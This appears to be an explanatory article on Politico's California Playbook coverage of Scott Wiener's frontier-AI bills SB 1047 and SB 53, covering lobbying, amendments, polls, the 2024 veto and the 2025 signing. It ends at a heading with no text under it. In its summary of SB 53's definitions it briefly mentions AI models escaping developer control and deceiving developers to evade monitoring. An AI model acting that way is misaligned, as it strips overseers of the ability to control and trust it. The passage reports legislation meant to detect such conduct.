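# Politico's California Playbook on Scott Wiener's frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2025

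## The newsletter, the two bills and the sources for this account

California Playbook ("Playbook" for short) is a newsletter on California politics from Politico, an American politics and policy news company founded in 2007. In 2024 and 2025 it covered two bills by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Both dealt with frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later.

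A California law on this subject reaches much of the industry. The state has 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech* (2025), though the governor's office has an interest in reporting a high number. SB 1047 would have applied to any AI company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

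### Playbook, its readers and its writers

Politico started California Playbook in 2015 as its first product in the state, its editors recalled in a staff memo. They called it their "flagship newsletter on Golden State politics". Talking Biz News, a trade site about journalism, reproduced the memo.

The best outside evidence on Playbook's readership comes from a competitor, the Sacramento politics publication Capitol Weekly (2025), which called Playbook "essential daily reading" at the Capitol and jokingly put itself in the same class. This is an opinion from a ranking of influential people, where praise is common, and it gives no subscriber count. In another memo, which Talking Biz News obtained, Politico described the audience for its California coverage as policy and political professionals. If that description of the whole operation also holds for Playbook, the newsletter's readers probably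 included many of the people working for or against Wiener's bills.

Lara Korte and Dustin Gardiner wrote Playbook in 2024. Korte had come from the Sacramento Bee two years earlier to write it with Jeremy White, as Ahmed reported in *Korte joins Politico to co-author California Playbook* (2022). Gardiner came from the San Francisco Chronicle and replaced White, who moved to covering the legislature. The memo announcing that change is undated, but it credits White with five years on Playbook, and White had joined in 2018, so the change probably came in 2023. Korte was still at Politico on May 30, 2024, when she represented it on a panel about covering the Capitol, which Capitol Weekly recorded. She has since left and covers the U.S. military in the Middle East, according to her Stars and Stripes staff biography, *Lara Korte*.

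The independent record is thinner for 2025 and lacks the names of that year's Playbook authors, though it does include the editor above them, Christopher Cadelago, whom Politico made its editorial director for California that year. Capitol Weekly reports that he used his knowledge of the issues to shape the newsletter and that the California bureau had tripled in size.

Politico also covered AI in California outside Playbook. In January 2025 it hired Tyler Katzenberger to report on technology policy (Roush, *Politico hires Katzenberger to cover tech policy*, 2025). Two months later Emma Anderson became California tech editor, directing news coverage of state policy on social media, AI and privacy (Roush, *Politico names Anderson its California tech editor*, 2025). Politico also publishes a technology newsletter, Digital Future Daily, which ran items on AI safety and AI regulation in the spring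 of 2024 but is not specifically about California. Its paid service, Politico Pro, has its own newsletters. "Politico reported" in an article about SB 1047 could refer to any of these.

### How a California bill reaches the governor

The legislature has two houses, the Senate and the Assembly. A bill can begin in either, and "SB" marks one that began in the Senate. Committees examine and often amend a bill before the full house votes, and then the other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Two thirds of each house can override a veto.

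The Senate passed SB 1047 32–1 in May 2024, and the Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on August 28. The Senate accepted the amendments 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature did not override the veto.

Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis of the bill for members. It usually explains the text, gives the history and includes arguments from supporters and opponents. An important source for this account is *SB 53* (2025), the analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on September 11, 2025. The Senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill 37–0. The analysis covers the bill as amended on September 5 and compares it with SB 1047.

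### What each bill required

Both bills used the same compute threshold, applying when training a model took more than 10^26 operations. This is the total for the training run, although the committee's summary of SB 1047 wrongly adds "per second". Each bill also had a financial test. SB 1047's was based on what a model cost to train, while SB 53's is based on what the company and its affiliates earned in the previous calendar year.

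The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 as amended on September 5, 2025. The SB 1047 column draws on the committee's summary and on *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary written while the bill awaited Newsom's decision.

| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of versions fine-tuned (trained further) for more than $10 million | "Frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties for "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million |
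| **Safety plans** | A written safety and security protocol, public in redacted form and reviewed every year; "reasonable care" to avoid critical harm | Large developers publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year; all frontier developers publish a transparency report with each new model |
| **Third-party audits** | Every year, from 2026 | None; an earlier version had them from 2030 |
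| **Shutdown ability** | Developers must be able to shut down fully the models they control | No such duty |
| **Liability** | The attorney general can seek damages, court orders and, in limited circumstances, penalties of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat offenses | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers that fail to publish, fail to report or break their own framework |
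| **Incident reports** | Developers must give notice of safety incidents | To the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents; not for contractors |
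| **CalCompute** | A consortium to plan a public computing cluster | The same, if the legislature provides the money |
| **Changing the thresholds** | A state agency and a new board could update them by regulation | The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year from 2027 |

The bills differ most in what they require before a model's release. Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed safeguards in place before training began. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not lawfully have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 does not prohibit such releases. It requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and lets the developer choose the method. The California Assembly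 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and noted that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

But SB 53 requires more than disclosure. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a voluntary policy becomes an enforceable one. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, by default every three months. The duty to comply is still only as demanding as the framework the company wrote for itself, and the law no longer provides for an outside auditor to check compliance.

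"Catastrophic risk" has a precise meaning in SB 53. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
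- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage. Neither does harm from information that was already public in much the same form.

The duty to report "critical safety incidents" is narrower than the name suggests, because three of the four kinds require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if death or bodily injury results. The fourth kind is reportable before anyone gets hurt. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

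The CalCompute provisions changed least between the two bills. Both bills called for a consortium to plan a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, because university researchers cannot afford as much computing as the large developers. Neither bill provided for building the cluster. SB 53 requires a report with a plan by January 1, 2027.

### Does SB 53 exempt developers below $500 million?

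SB 53 places lighter duties on developers with revenue below $500 million, as the committee's analysis shows. Some accounts report this correctly, but others describe these developers as exempt. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and must respect the whistleblower protections. Only a large developer has to write a framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments and run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

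The same analysis prints letters that support the "exempt" version, which helps explain where it comes from. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, praised the bill for "providing exemptions for smaller companies". The California Chamber of Commerce and two trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained that it covered powerful models "only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's wording is defensible, since a small company that never reaches 10^26 operations has no obligations under the bill. But the trade groups were wrong about the September 5 text they were describing, which already had two tiers.

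"Exempt" is close to accurate in one respect. As the committee describes the enforcement clause, the civil penalty applies to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skipped its transparency report would be breaking the law but would not face that penalty.

A startup that raised enough to spend $100 million on a training run, but had little revenue, would have been subject to all of SB 1047's requirements. Under SB 53, it is subject only to the lighter tier of requirements until its revenue passes the bill's threshold.

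### What second-hand evidence can show

This account's description of Politico's coverage is based on independent pages that cite or describe it. Politico's own pages were not consulted. Information about the bills comes mainly from public documents and outside commentary.

Many pages cite "Politico" without specifying whether the source is Playbook or a news article. The web address sometimes shows which it is, since Playbook and Digital Future Daily have separate sections of Politico's site. A byline is less helpful because White wrote Playbook for five years while also covering a wide range of California politics for Politico, so the name could appear on either. When the source remains unclear, it is safer to attribute the material to Politico than to Playbook.

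If an independent article accurately credits Politico with the news that a company opposed SB 1047, then Politico did report it. The article cannot show whether the item led the day's newsletter or sat near the bottom, whether its tone was skeptical or neutral, or whether it included a response from the bill's supporters. Public documents do not supply these details either. A letter in a committee's files can prove that the company opposed the bill, but not that Playbook reported it.

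The citations are also a skewed sample, because other writers tend to credit Politico for what they could not easily get elsewhere, such as an exclusive interview or a leaked letter. They have less reason to credit it for a vote count or a hearing date, which anyone could look up. A subject missing from the citations may therefore still have appeared in the newsletter, especially if it was routine news about the two bills.

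## SB 1047: the lobbying and the veto, 2024

### The Playbook editions

Reference material on SB 1047 cites at least five Playbook editions from 2024. Each citation gives the edition's date and title and supports one fact about the bill.

| Date | Title | Writer named | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 12** | "A brewing battle over AI" | Lara Korte | Which organizations sponsored the bill |
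| **June 21** | "Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento" | None | Y Combinator's opposition |
| **June 26** | "Big Tech and the little guy" | Lara Korte | The positions of Meta and Microsoft |
| **August 28** | "Newsom's scaled-back surrogate role" | Dustin Gardiner | A poll with about 70% support for the bill |
| **September 17** | "Act natural" | Korte and Gardiner | Support from the actors Mark Ruffalo, Sean Astin and Rosie Perez |

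Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, and Playbook was covering it within a week. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps draft it and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode, a youth organization then called Encode Justice.

The citations are not always precise. The June 26 citation supports a sentence that lists Meta among the companies that opposed the bill or had concerns about it, and Microsoft among those that proposed substantial amendments, so a reader cannot tell whether Playbook called Meta an outright opponent. The edition titles are only weak evidence of how prominent each item was, since newsletters often take their titles from the main item. If Playbook did, AI probably led the February and June editions, and the August poll was probably a smaller item in an edition mainly about Newsom's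 political role.

### Supporters and opponents

The organized opposition came late. The startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz began to campaign publicly in June, after the Senate had passed the bill with one vote against. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quoted Encode's Sunny Gandhi as saying he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

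Opponents mainly objected that the bill regulated models instead of their uses. They argued that a developer could become liable for what its customers did with a model or for changes they made to it. They also called the wording vague and said the costs would fall on startups and on open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to use and modify. Wiener called it a "light touch, basic safety bill" and pointed to its $100 million threshold for training costs. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, supported the aim of making developers accountable but noted that public bodies and coalitions of researchers also train models that the bill might affect.

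Wiener answered the two investors in a public letter on July 1. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's technological lead. The firm also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of its campaign. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. So did the California Chamber of Commerce and three trade associations: Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

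It is hard to say how much the lobbying over SB 1047 cost. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. But that total covers dozens of other policies too, and it stops before the busiest two months of the fight.

Some critics suspected that the largest AI companies wanted the bill because it would burden smaller competitors. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources in the campaign for it, argued that opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google proved this wrong. Their opposition is good evidence against the suspicion but not proof, because a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals more. The cost threshold is a better answer to the critics, since it exempted most small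 companies.

OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Wiener told CalMatters (2024) that he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted, but that Congress was paralyzed. He also said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

California Democrats in Congress made it politically easier to oppose the bill. In an August 15 letter, House members including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were still "in their infancy". They said the bill concentrated on extreme misuse and "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation and deepfakes, as Roll Call (2024) reported. Wiener had already responded to the complaint about omissions in July, when he told Goldman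 that other bills in the legislature dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. "You can't do everything in one bill", he said. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, whose district is in San Francisco, also opposed the bill.

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, backed it in late August, though he called it a "tough call". On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign it. Most of them were disagreeing with their current or former employer. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups also wrote to him, and later that month more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement supporting the bill.

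The September 17 edition of Playbook covered Hollywood's support for SB 1047. The union's reasons differed somewhat from the sponsors'. Astral Codex Ten described the union's letter to Newsom as mainly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, which the bill did not address, although a later open letter focused more on catastrophic risk.

### The August amendments

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times. The most important changes came from the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which approved the bill 11–3 on August 15, and they entered the text four days later. These dates come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a copy of the official history.

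The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen and enforced the law, but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models. They also changed the standard of conduct from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm to "reasonable care" to prevent it, which is closer to what negligence law already requires. According to *California Blinks*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, the amendments also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe. The attorney general could still act on an imminent threat to public safety.

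Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that regulation of this kind was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. After the amendments, he wrote in a letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning. Axios called this cautious support, while Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill. Both are fair readings of the letter, which favored the bill without formally endorsing it.

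The changes did not win over OpenAI, Meta or the House Democrats. The Democrats' letter has the same date as the committee vote, so it was probably a response to the older text. Lofgren still opposed the bill after the amendments and told KQED that AI risk was a matter for the federal government. Ari Kagan, co-founder of the AI company Momentum, had told lawmakers that the bill was needed to prevent a disaster like Chernobyl. He said the loss of the division weakened the bill, but he still supported it.

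### Could developers have gone to prison?

Y Combinator said that developers could go to jail for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". Both phrases appear in Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an editorial that supported the bill.

The claim had a basis in the bill's text. Until August, the bill would have required a developer to certify to the Frontier Model Division, "under penalty of perjury", that it had complied with the law. Perjury is a felony in California and can carry a prison sentence, but it requires knowingly making a false statement. A developer who certified tests that never took place might have committed perjury, but one who tested a model properly, certified this honestly and then failed to foresee how a criminal would use it would not have.

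Daniel Jeffries, head of the startup Kentaurus AI, had a better version of the objection. He told Goldman that the bill's standards were "frustratingly vague", yet developers would have to swear they had met them. That could well have worried an honest executive, but a vague standard also makes it harder for a prosecutor to prove that the executive knew the statement was false.

Y Combinator's claim was false as worded, though the earlier version of the bill did create a risk of prison for deliberate lying. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded, so the version that reached Newsom no longer carried that risk.

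Wiener's description of enforcement was not fully accurate either. His July letter said the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". If KQED's account of the amendments is right, the bill at that time also allowed suits before a catastrophe, and Wiener removed that power six weeks later.

No independent source says whether Playbook repeated the prison claim in its June 21 edition, which the citations mention only for Y Combinator's opposition.

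### What the polls measured

Both sides paid for polls. A survey for the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, found 77% in support. A survey for the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent, found 28% in support, 46% opposed and 26% neutral. The 49-point gap in support is far too large to be sampling error, and most of it comes from differences in the questions.

| | Center for AI Safety | California Chamber of Commerce |
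|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | Companies developing "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" | "Small startup companies" |
| **What the law does** | Requires safety tests before release, and safeguards if the tests find a danger | Creates a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" |
| **Penalty** | The attorney general could hold the company accountable | Possibly "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats" |
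| **Consequences mentioned** | Biological weapons, a power grid shutdown and disruption of the financial system, as harms the law could prevent | Companies leaving the state and taking jobs with them |

The Chamber's question was less accurate than the Center's. Few small startups could have reached the cost threshold, and the bill did not give an agency general control over how companies develop AI. The Center's question described the bill's main duties fairly well, but it named three frightening outcomes and no drawbacks, so it measured only how many people favor preventing disasters.

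Other supporters' polls had similar problems. Economic Security Project, an affiliate of another sponsor, commissioned a YouGov survey with nearly the same wording as the Center's and found 78% support among registered voters nationwide. Brice reported the result without saying who had paid for the survey.

The poll in Playbook's August 28 edition came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation. The institute's polls found about 59% support in July, 65% in early August and 70% in late August. The late August question was shorter and more mildly worded than the Center's. It described safety tests, and liability for developers who failed to take precautions and whose models then caused catastrophic harm, but like the Center's question, it left out the arguments against the bill. The rise in support over the summer means little unless all three polls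 used the same question.

The best single figure is probably 62% for and 25% against, from a poll whose wording people on both sides of the debate had agreed on. Astral Codex Ten's sources for it were supporters of the bill, but they had an obvious reason to prefer the higher numbers. A majority of Californians probably favored the bill when they heard a neutral description, but the effect of the wording suggests that many had no settled opinion about it.

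### The final votes

Several published counts of the last two votes are wrong. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists the members by name and confirms the Assembly's count of 48–16. Fortune (2024) reported 41–9, which may have been a count taken before everyone had voted, since 41 votes are enough to pass a bill in the 80-seat Assembly. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and its next release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave the Senate's final vote as 29–9 instead of 30–9. Astral Codex Ten repeated both of the office's figures.

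None of these differences changes the outcome. By the official count, the bill received six votes fewer than the 54 needed in the Assembly for a two-thirds vote to override a veto.

### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, close to the deadline. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, presented the central question as whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation that go into a model or on the "system's actual risks". He gave two reasons for rejecting the first approach:

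- Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".
- The bill ignored how people use a model. It would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he wrote that any law had to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. On the same day, he named the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, as one of the experts who would advise the state on new rules.

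Senator Scott Wiener's office complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom, in his veto message, had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted to regulate AI by how it is used. Such a law would cover a small model that helps run a power grid but not a large one that answers customers' questions.

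Regulating uses may not prevent the harms that SB 1047 was meant to address. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of a terrorist group that adapts a freely available model to make weapons. Such a group would ignore a California rule about permitted uses. The newsletter thezvi, which also supported the bill, added that a capable general model can quickly be used for almost any purpose once it is public, and that only the developer can take precautions before then. Newsom did not respond to this argument in his veto message. His approach suits harms such as biased decisions or leaks of medical data, where the user is a business or public agency that regulators can find and fine.

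### Why did he veto it?

No independent source records how Playbook explained the veto. The last edition that the citations link to the bill appeared 12 days before the veto. The explanations below come from Newsom, his critics and other news organizations.

Few commentators accepted that Newsom rejected the bill because it left out smaller models. thezvi noted that Newsom had worried about its "chilling effect" only weeks before, and doubted that a broader bill would have had a better chance. The newsletter found one person, the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who thought even part of the veto message was sincere, the part about wanting to regulate AI more in the future. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. This also counts against his stated reason, though he may have changed his mind, or objected to size-based duties only when they were strict.

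Concern for the industry as a whole is a more plausible motive, because Newsom had expressed it before the veto. "I want to maintain our dominance," he said at a conference in mid-September, adding that he felt responsible for the more extreme risks. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the bill's effects themselves had heard many companies call it dangerous and decided that a veto was safer.

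Others, including Transformer and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, attributed the veto to lobbying. Olle blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told KQED that few politicians were willing to oppose the largest technology companies. There is good evidence that the bill's opponents had access to Newsom. Transformer identified Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyist as Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant. The investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against the bill, was among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall in 2021. Astral Codex Ten referred its readers to Politico for more on Conway and other investors, but did not say whether the article was in Playbook.

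Access does not prove that lobbying decided the matter. Supporters also lobbied, and that year Newsom signed a bill limiting addictive social media feeds for minors over the objections of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta and Google. Still, Newsom's own account suggests that persuasion mattered. He told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was a bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". A governor who already wanted to protect the industry would also have been more receptive to its lobbyists, so the first two explanations are hard to separate.

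Presidential ambition is the explanation for the veto with the least evidence. Transformer asserted that Newsom was unwilling to alienate rich donors before a future campaign, and thezvi listed ambition as one possible motive among several. KQED also mentioned it but noted that his ambitions were presumably on hold because Kamala Harris was running for president. None of them cited a statement or document from Newsom's circle. The polls also complicate the theory, since they gave a candidate concerned with voters rather than donors a reason to sign the bill.

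## SB 53: the second bill and its signing, 2025

Wiener introduced a second bill, SB 53, within months of the veto. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025), an explainer for the news site Tech Policy Press, dates its introduction to January in one place and February in another. Wiener probably filed the bill in January and announced its contents a month later. At first it had two main parts, protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and the CalCompute plan. The Senate's 37–0 vote was almost certainly on this smaller version, because SB 53 had reached the Assembly's committees by July. Wiener said in February that he was "closely monitoring" the experts Newsom had asked for advice, and he added the more contested duties only after they reported.

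### What the working group recommended

Newsom convened those experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, on the day he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025.

The group did not endorse any bill. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Because companies have most of the technical knowledge, they would design their own safety practices, but they would disclose them so that others could check their claims. The group called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. It wanted the protections to cover contractors and third parties as well as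 employees, and it recommended that outside bodies assess the companies' safety practices.

The group argued that evidence of danger was growing quickly. Between its March draft and June report, it saw more evidence that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and more reason to worry about losing control of models. It also warned that competition was leading companies to neglect safety.

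According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, these recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, even though Li had opposed SB 1047. But the report did not seriously discuss legal liability, the part of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest. Wiener could therefore bring back much of his first bill with the support of Newsom's own advisers, as long as he left liability out.

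### Wiener's July expansion

Wiener announced the larger bill on July 9. It required the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property, and to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and write safety protocols. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as making those commitments binding on everyone.

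Wiener called the bill a "work in progress". Politico reported in July that he had written to several AI companies for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill", according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization. None of the outlets that relay Politico's reporting on SB 53 names Playbook as the source.

An Assembly committee then made the bill stricter. It added annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, citing the working group's recommendation. The audits would not start until 2030 because few firms could yet do the work, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The committee also added the 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats.

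### What the late-summer amendments changed

The Assembly Appropriations Committee decides in private which bills reach the full Assembly. SB 53 came out of that committee in a weaker form on August 29 and was amended again on September 5. The table compares the earlier drafts with the law, based on reports in Transformer and the San Francisco Public Press.

| | Earlier drafts | The law |
|---|---|---|
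| **Third-party audits** | Every year from 2030 | None |
| **Protected whistleblowers** | Employees, contractors, board members and officers | Employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents |
| **Theft of model weights** | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable only if it leads to injury or death |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million | $1 million |
| **Revenue of a "large" developer** | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
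| **Casualties in a "catastrophic" incident** | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The last change made the law stricter. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, had told Wiener at a hearing that a hundred deaths "seems like a lot". Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, later said of the figure, "We had to pick a number."

The loss of the audits mattered most. Transformer wrote that without them the bill was more "trust" than "verify", and that enforcement would depend almost entirely on insiders who chose to speak up. A few days later, the September 5 amendments removed the bill's protections for contractors, which reduced the number of insiders who could speak up safely.

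The revenue change is one of the findings that other outlets credit to Politico. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill* cites Politico for the point that companies with less than $500 million in revenue need only disclose high-level safety details. This is more accurate than the common claim that SB 53 exempts them. Gizmodo adds that legislators made the change partly at the industry's request, but it is unclear from the wording whether this also came from Politico.

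Nobody has taken responsibility for the individual edits. Mebust said they came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He confirmed that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with the trade association TechNet. Wiener said in a September 17 interview that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff told the San Francisco Public Press that they were "unable to answer" questions about who had asked for which edits.

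Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, gave a partial explanation for the whistleblower change. Gandhi said companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought the concern was legitimate and called the result a balance.

### How the lobbying differed from 2024

In 2024, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047, and investors campaigned against it in public. AI developers were much quieter about SB 53. They made most of their objections in Wiener's office, according to Transformer, and complained of needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

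The first complaint was weak, because most of the companies already published safety policies and reports on their models, though not consistently. Wiener had largely met the second by allowing redactions. A company must give a reason for each redaction, but the state has no power to inspect the redacted material. The worry about a patchwork of state laws was stronger, since a developer could face different duties in every state. But Congress had passed no general AI law, and in July the U.S. Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

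Anthropic became the first major AI developer to endorse the bill, days before the final votes. Its co-founder Jack Clark said that federal standards remained essential but that California had created a strong framework. The endorsement went further than the company's cautious letter about SB 1047. Anthropic probably risked little by endorsing the bill, since it already had a published safety policy and the law would hold its competitors to something similar.

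In an August 11 letter to Newsom, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies from doing similar work twice. Transformer replied that the proposal would in effect let companies ignore California's rules. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's stated interest in harmonizing the rules "very disingenuous" because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation.

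The proposal also had a practical problem. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release about the bill from Senator Scott Wiener, pointed out that the EU's rules have companies give their safety plans to a government agency in private. If signing the European code had counted as compliance, Californians could have lost the public disclosure that was SB 53's main purpose.

Politico reported in mid-August that OpenAI had also hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the past year, including Lehane, according to Transformer. The hires show that OpenAI was investing in access to the party that governs California, but Transformer's account does not include the number who worked on SB 53. Politico had reported in July that AI companies were lobbying more nationwide and that influential technology and finance figures were concentrating on California, according to the San Francisco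 Public Press.

Trade associations opposed the bill most strongly. Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Newsom for a veto, and the Consumer Technology Association, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it. Google and Meta belong to some of these groups, so they could stay out of the argument while the groups opposed the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, another opponent, warned against "undue burdens" on innovative companies. Wiener had answered a similar objection at a September 11 hearing, when the Republican legislator Diane Dixon asked how the state could be sure it would not stifle innovation. He said that a serious accident would provoke a backlash far worse for innovation than a "very light touch" bill.

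**Andreessen Horowitz** wanted a federal standard. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for startups but wrongly regulated how companies develop AI, which he argued could squeeze out startups and entrench the largest firms. The law's two tiers address that concern well. His case for national rules is stronger. Anthropic and Newsom both agreed that Washington should set standards, but disagreed with him about whether California should wait.

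The industry was also preparing for elections. Meta launched a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed another super PAC, Leading the Future. Regardless of what happened to SB 53, the money gave legislators a reason to worry about the next AI bill.

### The signing

The Assembly passed SB 53 57–7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the amended bill 29–8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

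Newsom said the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. The working group's three leaders were more measured. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), they said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report, without saying that it carried them out.

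Politico got statements from two of the companies that had opposed SB 1047, as Lima-Strong reported. Meta called the law "a positive step" toward "balanced AI regulation", and OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Politico noted that neither company had openly championed the bill. KQED received the same statement from Meta but took it as a sign that other developers had come to support Wiener's effort. Politico's reading fits the evidence better, because Meta praised the law after Newsom had signed it and OpenAI had asked in August for a way around it.

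### A workable law, or safety traded away?

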